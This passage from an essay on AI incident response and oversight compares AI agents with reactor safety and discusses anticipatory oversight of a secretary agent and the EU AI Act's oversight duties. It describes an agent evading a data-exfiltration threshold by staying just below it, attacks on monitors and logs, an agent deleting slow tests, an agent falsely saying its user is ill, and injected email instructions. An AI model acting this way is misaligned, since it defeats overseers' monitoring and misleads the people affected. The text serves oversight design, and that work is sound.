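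The agencies also ask developers to share *near-misses*, events that could easily have become control incidents but didn't. The nuclear industry learned the value of this from the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency pumps because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at low power and the operators found the leak in about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

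Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record for such incidents, covering the agent's task and tools, the limit it crossed, how people detected and contained it, and the conditions for restarting. It also recommends keeping observed behaviour separate from guesses about the agent's intentions. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. Similarly, when an agent's log records that it has stopped, the operator should check whether it is still running.

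A symptom-based plan can't start if nobody notices a symptom. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on July 18 and that went undetected for 72 days. He also notes that the October practices are written mainly for laboratories, while about half of the incidents he reviewed affected somebody outside them. He has a commercial interest in selling security services, but his objection is good, because the police couldn't have shut down the model and might not have known that a model had written to them.

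### Vital functions for an AI system

Nobody has agreed on a list of vital functions for AI. For a single agent, though, we can put together a plausible one from the October practices:

| Function | Reading that shows it is working | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the agent | A regular test of the stop command succeeds | Cut the machine's power |
| The agent reaches only permitted systems | A separate network log shows no other connections | Disconnect the machine |
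| The agent uses only its own passwords | Nobody has used the decoy passwords | Revoke every password it could have found |
| People can see what the agent does | The monitor reports every minute | Pause the agent until the monitor works |
| People can undo its changes | A test restore from last night's copy succeeds | Pause the agent and repair the backups |

The decoy passwords are an example of what the agencies call *canaries*. No legitimate job requires them, so if somebody uses one, the agent has probably gone somewhere it shouldn't, however it got there.

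The engineer could automate most of this table, but the automated plan would sometimes stop her agent for no good reason. If the monitor crashes one night in 50 and she loses a night's work each time, she loses about seven nights a year. That loss seems reasonable for an agent with access to customer records, but rather high for one that sorts test data.

However, the list has a serious gap. If the agent speeds up the tests by deleting the slow ones, all five functions still work. They show whether people control the agent, but not whether its work is good. A reactor's functions come from physics, which limits the ways a core can overheat, but nobody has a comparable theory of the ways an agent can do harm.

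### A reactor doesn't read the plan

Steam at Three Mile Island raised the water level and misled the operators, but without any intent to deceive. A reactor behaves the same way whether or not its emergency procedures are secret, while an AI agent might adapt to them. Under the company's contingency plan, for example, the on-call engineer steps in if more than a gigabyte leaves the network in an hour. An agent that had read the plan could send 0.9 gigabytes an hour and get nearly 12 gigabytes out between seven in the evening and eight in the morning.

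Overseers therefore have to protect their instruments in a way that reactor designers don't. The October practices include keeping agents away from monitors and logs, and treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. The TechRadar article suggests relying on records made by the system that receives the agent's actions, because the agent has less opportunity to alter them.

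A reactor also stays in one place. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They suggested basing containment on the agent's permissions instead, which would mean withdrawing its access everywhere at once. This works only if someone controls that access. Somani and colleagues point out that people can obtain and modify open-source models with little oversight, so there may be no one who can stop a copy running on a stranger's computer.

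Some AI failures may also leave less time to respond than a reactor accident. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than an hour before the core started to melt, and would have avoided the worst if they had turned the pumps back up. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can respond. The response to those failures has to be automatic, so people must decide beforehand what a program may shut down without human approval.

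Shutting systems down too readily can also do damage. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and warns that operators who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. Stopping a coding agent means losing a night's work, but stopping an agent that schedules ambulances could lead to deaths unless dispatchers can take over by hand.

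The comparison with reactors works better for a whole country than for a single agent. A country's vital functions include electricity, clean water, medical care, communications and payments, and people mostly know how to measure whether these are working. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better prepared for a rogue agent, a human hacker or a faulty software update, and it can restore the supply before identifying the cause. It does need to know which pumps depend on software and keep enough people who remember how to run them by hand. An AI deliberately attacking the country could still attack the backups, and running the pumps by hand would not stop it.

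## Limits set in advance: a secretary agent and the EU AI Act

An emergency plan settles in advance what people will do when something goes wrong. An overseer can also settle in advance how an agent should do its ordinary work, which helps with harm that never looks like an emergency. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a case of this kind. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who questioned resilience against superintelligent AI.)

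A professor who leads a research group has an AI agent that sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines the less important ones and passes on anything that needs her attention. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar person or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already filled the calendar, so students get far more than their share of the refusals. Although the professor might have approved each refusal, she would never have approved this pattern, because she regards supervising students as one of her main duties.

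### Checking each action, or checking the totals

The professor could approve each action herself. If the agent handles 40 messages an hour for eight hours and she spends a minute on each, checking takes her five hours and 20 minutes a day, which defeats the purpose of having a secretary. Even then, she might miss the problem, because she would see each refusal separately, with a good reason attached.

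She could instead review the totals every Friday. Suppose 60 people ask for meetings in a week, 12 of them students. The agent declines 9 of the 12 students and 12 of the other 48 people. That makes 21 refusals out of 60, or 35%, which looks normal for a busy professor. If she thinks to count students separately, she finds that the agent turned away 75% of them and 25% of everyone else. But by Friday it is too late for a student who needed advice before a Thursday deadline.

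In another example from Baum and colleagues, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who asked for it and has good reason to read it. After half a dozen such decisions, confidential work has spread far more widely than the professor would allow, and she can't get it back.

### Terms instead of forecasts

Baum and colleagues call both kinds of checking *reactive*. They want to add *anticipatory oversight*, in which the professor writes down the terms of the job before the agent starts. The word "anticipatory" is slightly misleading, because Wildavsky used "anticipation" for predicting dangers and preventing them. The professor sets terms without forecasting what the agent will do, just as she might instruct a new assistant without guessing which letters he will write.

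Her terms, which Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*, have four parts:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first when aims conflict | Keep the calendar workable, but put students before journalists |
| Permissions | Which actions, data and people are within its scope | It may decline meetings but may not send out unpublished work |
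| Considerations | Which values and duties it should weigh when no rule settles the case | Supervising students is a central duty |
| Escalation triggers | When it must hand a decision back | The request is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, or its refusals are starting to form a pattern |

The permissions resemble the rules that Schneider's monitors enforce, but one consideration can outweigh another. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from the media, but one such request might come from a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues think that no list of rules could cover every such exception, so the agent needs the reasons behind the rules.

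Some of these reasons come from the professor's roles. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as a member of a university she has to follow its confidentiality policy. Her roles can conflict, for instance if a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, and the agenda may have to specify which comes first.

The agenda counts as oversight only if the agent *tracks* it, meaning the agent would behave differently if the agenda were different. Baum and colleagues borrow an example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The professor could check for a similar fault by running the agent on last month's requests, once with the line about students and once without it. If the agent declines the same meetings both times, the line has no effect.

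Training can make an agent more likely to follow such terms, and software can enforce some of them whatever the agent is inclined to do. A ban on sending out manuscripts is much more secure if the agent can't open the folder they're in.

The professor then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She may not have realised how strongly she felt about supervision until she saw the agent refuse nine student requests in a row. She could now add a rule that the agent must offer a student another time in the same week before declining. This helps next week's students but not the nine already refused. To find such gaps sooner, Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated work before the agent deals with real people.

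### Do the triggers depend on a forecast?

Baum and colleagues list four kinds of escalation trigger: uncertainty on the agent's part, a new situation, high stakes, and drift in the agent's behaviour over time. The first three would probably have missed the neglect of students, because each refusal was a routine, low-stakes decision with an obvious justification. Only a trigger for drift could have caught it, and somebody has to decide what that trigger measures.

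If the professor writes "tell me when you have declined three students in a week", she has predicted a kind of failure, though not any particular refusal.

A more general trigger requires less foresight. Suppose the agent must hand back control when it declines any group more than twice as often as people overall. In the example, 75% is more than twice 35%, so the trigger would go off. The professor would only need to foresee that *some* group might lose out, and to choose sensible groups. If she had grouped people by university instead of by role, the students would have been mixed in with her colleagues and the trigger might not have gone off.

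General triggers also produce more false alarms. If the agent declined 35% of requests at random, it would turn away both members of a group of two about 12% of the time. Waiting until a group has made five requests reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the agent may have turned away four or five students by then.

So the triggers depend on forecasts. Whoever sets a drift trigger has to guess which patterns might matter, and an uncertainty trigger works only if the agent becomes uncertain when it is about to make a mistake. The simulated runs are forecasts too. None of this is action prediction, but Baum and colleagues still rely on some foresight, since they expect the professor to include the trade-offs she can already anticipate and to discover others by inspection.

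### Answering for what nobody foresaw

Suppose the professor wrote a reasonable agenda and inspected the agent's work carefully, but the agent still revealed a confidential draft in a way that nothing in its record suggested. She didn't foresee this harm and couldn't have prevented it at the time. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible, and call this a *responsibility gap*.

Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes an explanation to the people harmed. They call this *strict moral answerability*, "strict" because it doesn't depend on whether she was at fault. She is answerable because she could have taken precautions earlier against this type of harm, even if she couldn't have stopped this instance. She is open to blame only if she can show neither that her agenda was right nor that she had a good excuse for the gap in it.

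On this view, the test is whether her agenda was adequate to her role. This test doesn't require foreseeing particular actions, but it does require broader foresight, because we can't judge whether precautions were adequate without some idea of the harms a person in her position should have considered.

They discuss the objection that all this may create only an illusion of control, since the professor could keep a well-written agenda and regular inspection records while the agent carried on as before. They reply that their framework makes this pretence easier to spot, because an agenda that gives reasons differs from a checklist, reading the agent's work for patterns differs from filing it, and the professor has to answer for harm regardless of her paperwork. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion. Rerunning old requests under a changed agenda would probably be a better safeguard,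 since it could show that the agenda had no effect.

Another objection concerns *moral luck*, which arises when we judge people for things that depended on chance. Two professors might write the same agenda, but only one has students who need urgent help that week. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework changes where luck matters but doesn't remove it. They argue that bad luck doesn't make a reasonable agenda negligent, because the unlucky professor can still justify or excuse what she did, and accepting some luck is part of having a role. Both professors are answerable in principle, though in practice nobody is likely to ask the lucky one for an explanation.

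Under the framework, the developer must also build the agent so that overseers can express the agenda as reasons, compare the agent's record with it, and revise it without a long delay. Baum and colleagues think people should postpone using any high-risk system that doesn't support this, and they believe the evidence suggests that current systems don't. They also limit their account to one person overseeing agents in a single setting, so it doesn't cover agents that negotiate with each other or hundreds of agents that cooperate on an attack.

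### What the EU AI Act requires people to know

A similar problem arises in law on a larger scale. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that regulators usually assume an organisation can predict and control the risks its activities create. Legal responsibility for a faulty machine likewise depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them.

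The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it. The main duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights before the system goes on sale. The provider must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. These duties cover only risks that the system's design or adequate technical information for users can reasonably reduce.

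Article 9 also requires testing against probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. For example, a provider might decide that the secretary may send a confidential file to the wrong person in no more than one message in 10,000. This involves forecasting how often the error will occur, but the article doesn't require the provider to predict particular actions.

The provider must also evaluate other risks that come to light once people are using the system. In effect, a risk that nobody foresaw becomes a known risk once found, and the provider has to deal with it in the next round.

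The overseer's own knowledge is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret what it produces
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

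The duty to prepare for unexpected performance is the most important one here, because it means lawmakers didn't expect the list of foreseeable risks to be complete. The provider must make detection possible, but no design can guarantee that an overseer will notice what matters.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight fits Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective while the system is in use. They count writing and revising the agenda as part of that period. Their reading is plausible, since checking agents only after they act would often be ineffective, but Article 14 doesn't mention an agenda.

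### After release

Articles 72 and 73 apply once a high-risk system is on the market. According to the law firm CMS's summary, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes data on how it interacts with other AI systems. For instance, if two professors' secretary agents kept rescheduling the same meeting, no one could fully explain why from either professor's records alone.

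Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the aims. According to the *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide* (2026) from Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, a provider normally has 15 days to report, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident is widespread or severe. Reporting within these deadlines may help protect people from later incidents, but it is far too slow to stop one that is still going on.

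An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the duties. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints its text. Articles 9 and 14, and the deployers' duties in Article 26, now apply from:

- December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems connected with products that EU safety laws in Annex I already cover.

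The postponement covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply, even though the articles themselves aren't postponed. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

Systems already on the market are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. If a provider replaces an agent's underlying model every few months, whether the agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

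### The secretary as a high-risk system

An ordinary secretary agent probably wouldn't be high-risk under the Act. If it were, the first difficulty would be deciding which of its failures were foreseeable, since that depends on how broadly we describe them. It would be easy to foresee that an agent that declines meetings might treat some people worse than others, but impossible to foresee that it would turn away a particular student on Tuesday at 10:40.

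Reed and colleagues cite a suggestion by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. That seems right for particular errors but too pessimistic for broad kinds. Since Article 9 is about risks, the broad description is probably the more relevant one. The table gives one plausible reading of four failures:

| Failure | Reasonably foreseeable? | Who could notice it first? |
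|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a manuscript to the wrong person | Yes, since any agent that attaches files may attach the wrong one | The provider, in tests |
| It follows instructions that somebody planted in an email | Yes, since researchers have documented many such attacks | The provider, in tests |
| It turns away most of the students | Yes as unequal treatment, but hardly as a breach of this professor's duties | The students, or the professor if she compares groups |
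| It tells people that the professor is ill because those conversations end sooner | Yes as a false statement, but probably not as this particular habit | Anyone who knows she is well |

The third failure results from combining two facts that are harmless separately. The provider may know that its agent tends to protect meetings already in the calendar, and the professor knows that her students ask late. Reed and colleagues describe this as a general problem with AI supply chains, where developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, and users may never learn about the weaknesses.

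A good provider could close much of this gap by warning customers that the agent favours early requests and giving them a weekly count of refusals for each group. Article 9 covers both measures, since they reduce the risk through technical information and design. The professor would still have to define the groups and check the count.

When one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the amended Act also requires the original provider to tell the new provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should make this change.

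Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. If the university is the deployer, it might assign the professor, who would be responsible for noticing unexpected behaviour in daily use. The provider would look for problems across all its customers. Baum and colleagues add that it is unclear whether writing an agenda could modify the system so much that the law would treat the deployer as a provider, with all a provider's duties.

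Missed supervision meetings probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, so the authorities might never hear of them. The students would be the first to notice something wrong, but each would know only about a single refusal. On Baum and colleagues' account, the students have the moral standing to demand an answer from the professor. For their complaints to become useful evidence, the university would need a place to submit them and someone to compare them.

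### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The secretary probably runs on a general-purpose model, which its developer may have sold to thousands of other companies for other jobs. Foresight is harder for that developer than for the secretary's provider, because the model has no single intended use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what such a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems people connect it to. They consider methods for anticipating misuse immature and report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

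Articles 53 and 55 of the Act set separate duties for these developers, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is meant to help them comply. Under the amended Act, the European Commission must assess whether such codes cover those duties and publish its assessment of their adequacy. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives must also keep checking whether participants achieve the codes' objectives.

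Regulators can often check whether a developer is monitoring its systems sooner than they can check whether its forecast was right. Suppose a developer estimates that within a year its models will be able to handle all of a professor's correspondence unaided. A regulator can examine the reasoning at once but has to wait a year to learn whether the estimate was right. If the developer promises to search its usage records every week for agents that mislead their users, the regulator can check next week whether it did. A forecast gives people time to prepare safeguards before the model exists, which monitoring can't do, but monitoring may reveal a problem that the forecast left out.

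### Can the law rely on human oversight?

Requiring human oversight doesn't ensure that people can provide it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseers miss errors, introduce errors and biases of their own, and sometimes face a task that no human could do. Reed and colleagues go further and argue that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI systems act autonomously. The professor's case supports both criticisms. If the university names her as the overseer of 320 messages a day, it can hold her responsible, but the students gain little protection.

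Gaube and colleagues reply that human oversight can't deal with every risk, so it should be one deliberately designed layer in a wider system of risk management. They also divide oversight into layers. Some people watch individual outputs as they appear, others look for problems across many cases over days or weeks, and others enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who is bad at one of these tasks may not be needed for it if someone else does it well.

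This is a good reply to the claim that human oversight is useless, but anyone who makes it must accept that a law requiring a competent person and a stop button isn't enough. In the secretary's case, the second layer matters most because one professor sees only 12 student requests a week, while a provider with 1,000 similar customers could examine 12,000 and detect a bias much too small for any one professor to notice. To do that, the provider would need data from the professors' correspondence, some of which is confidential.
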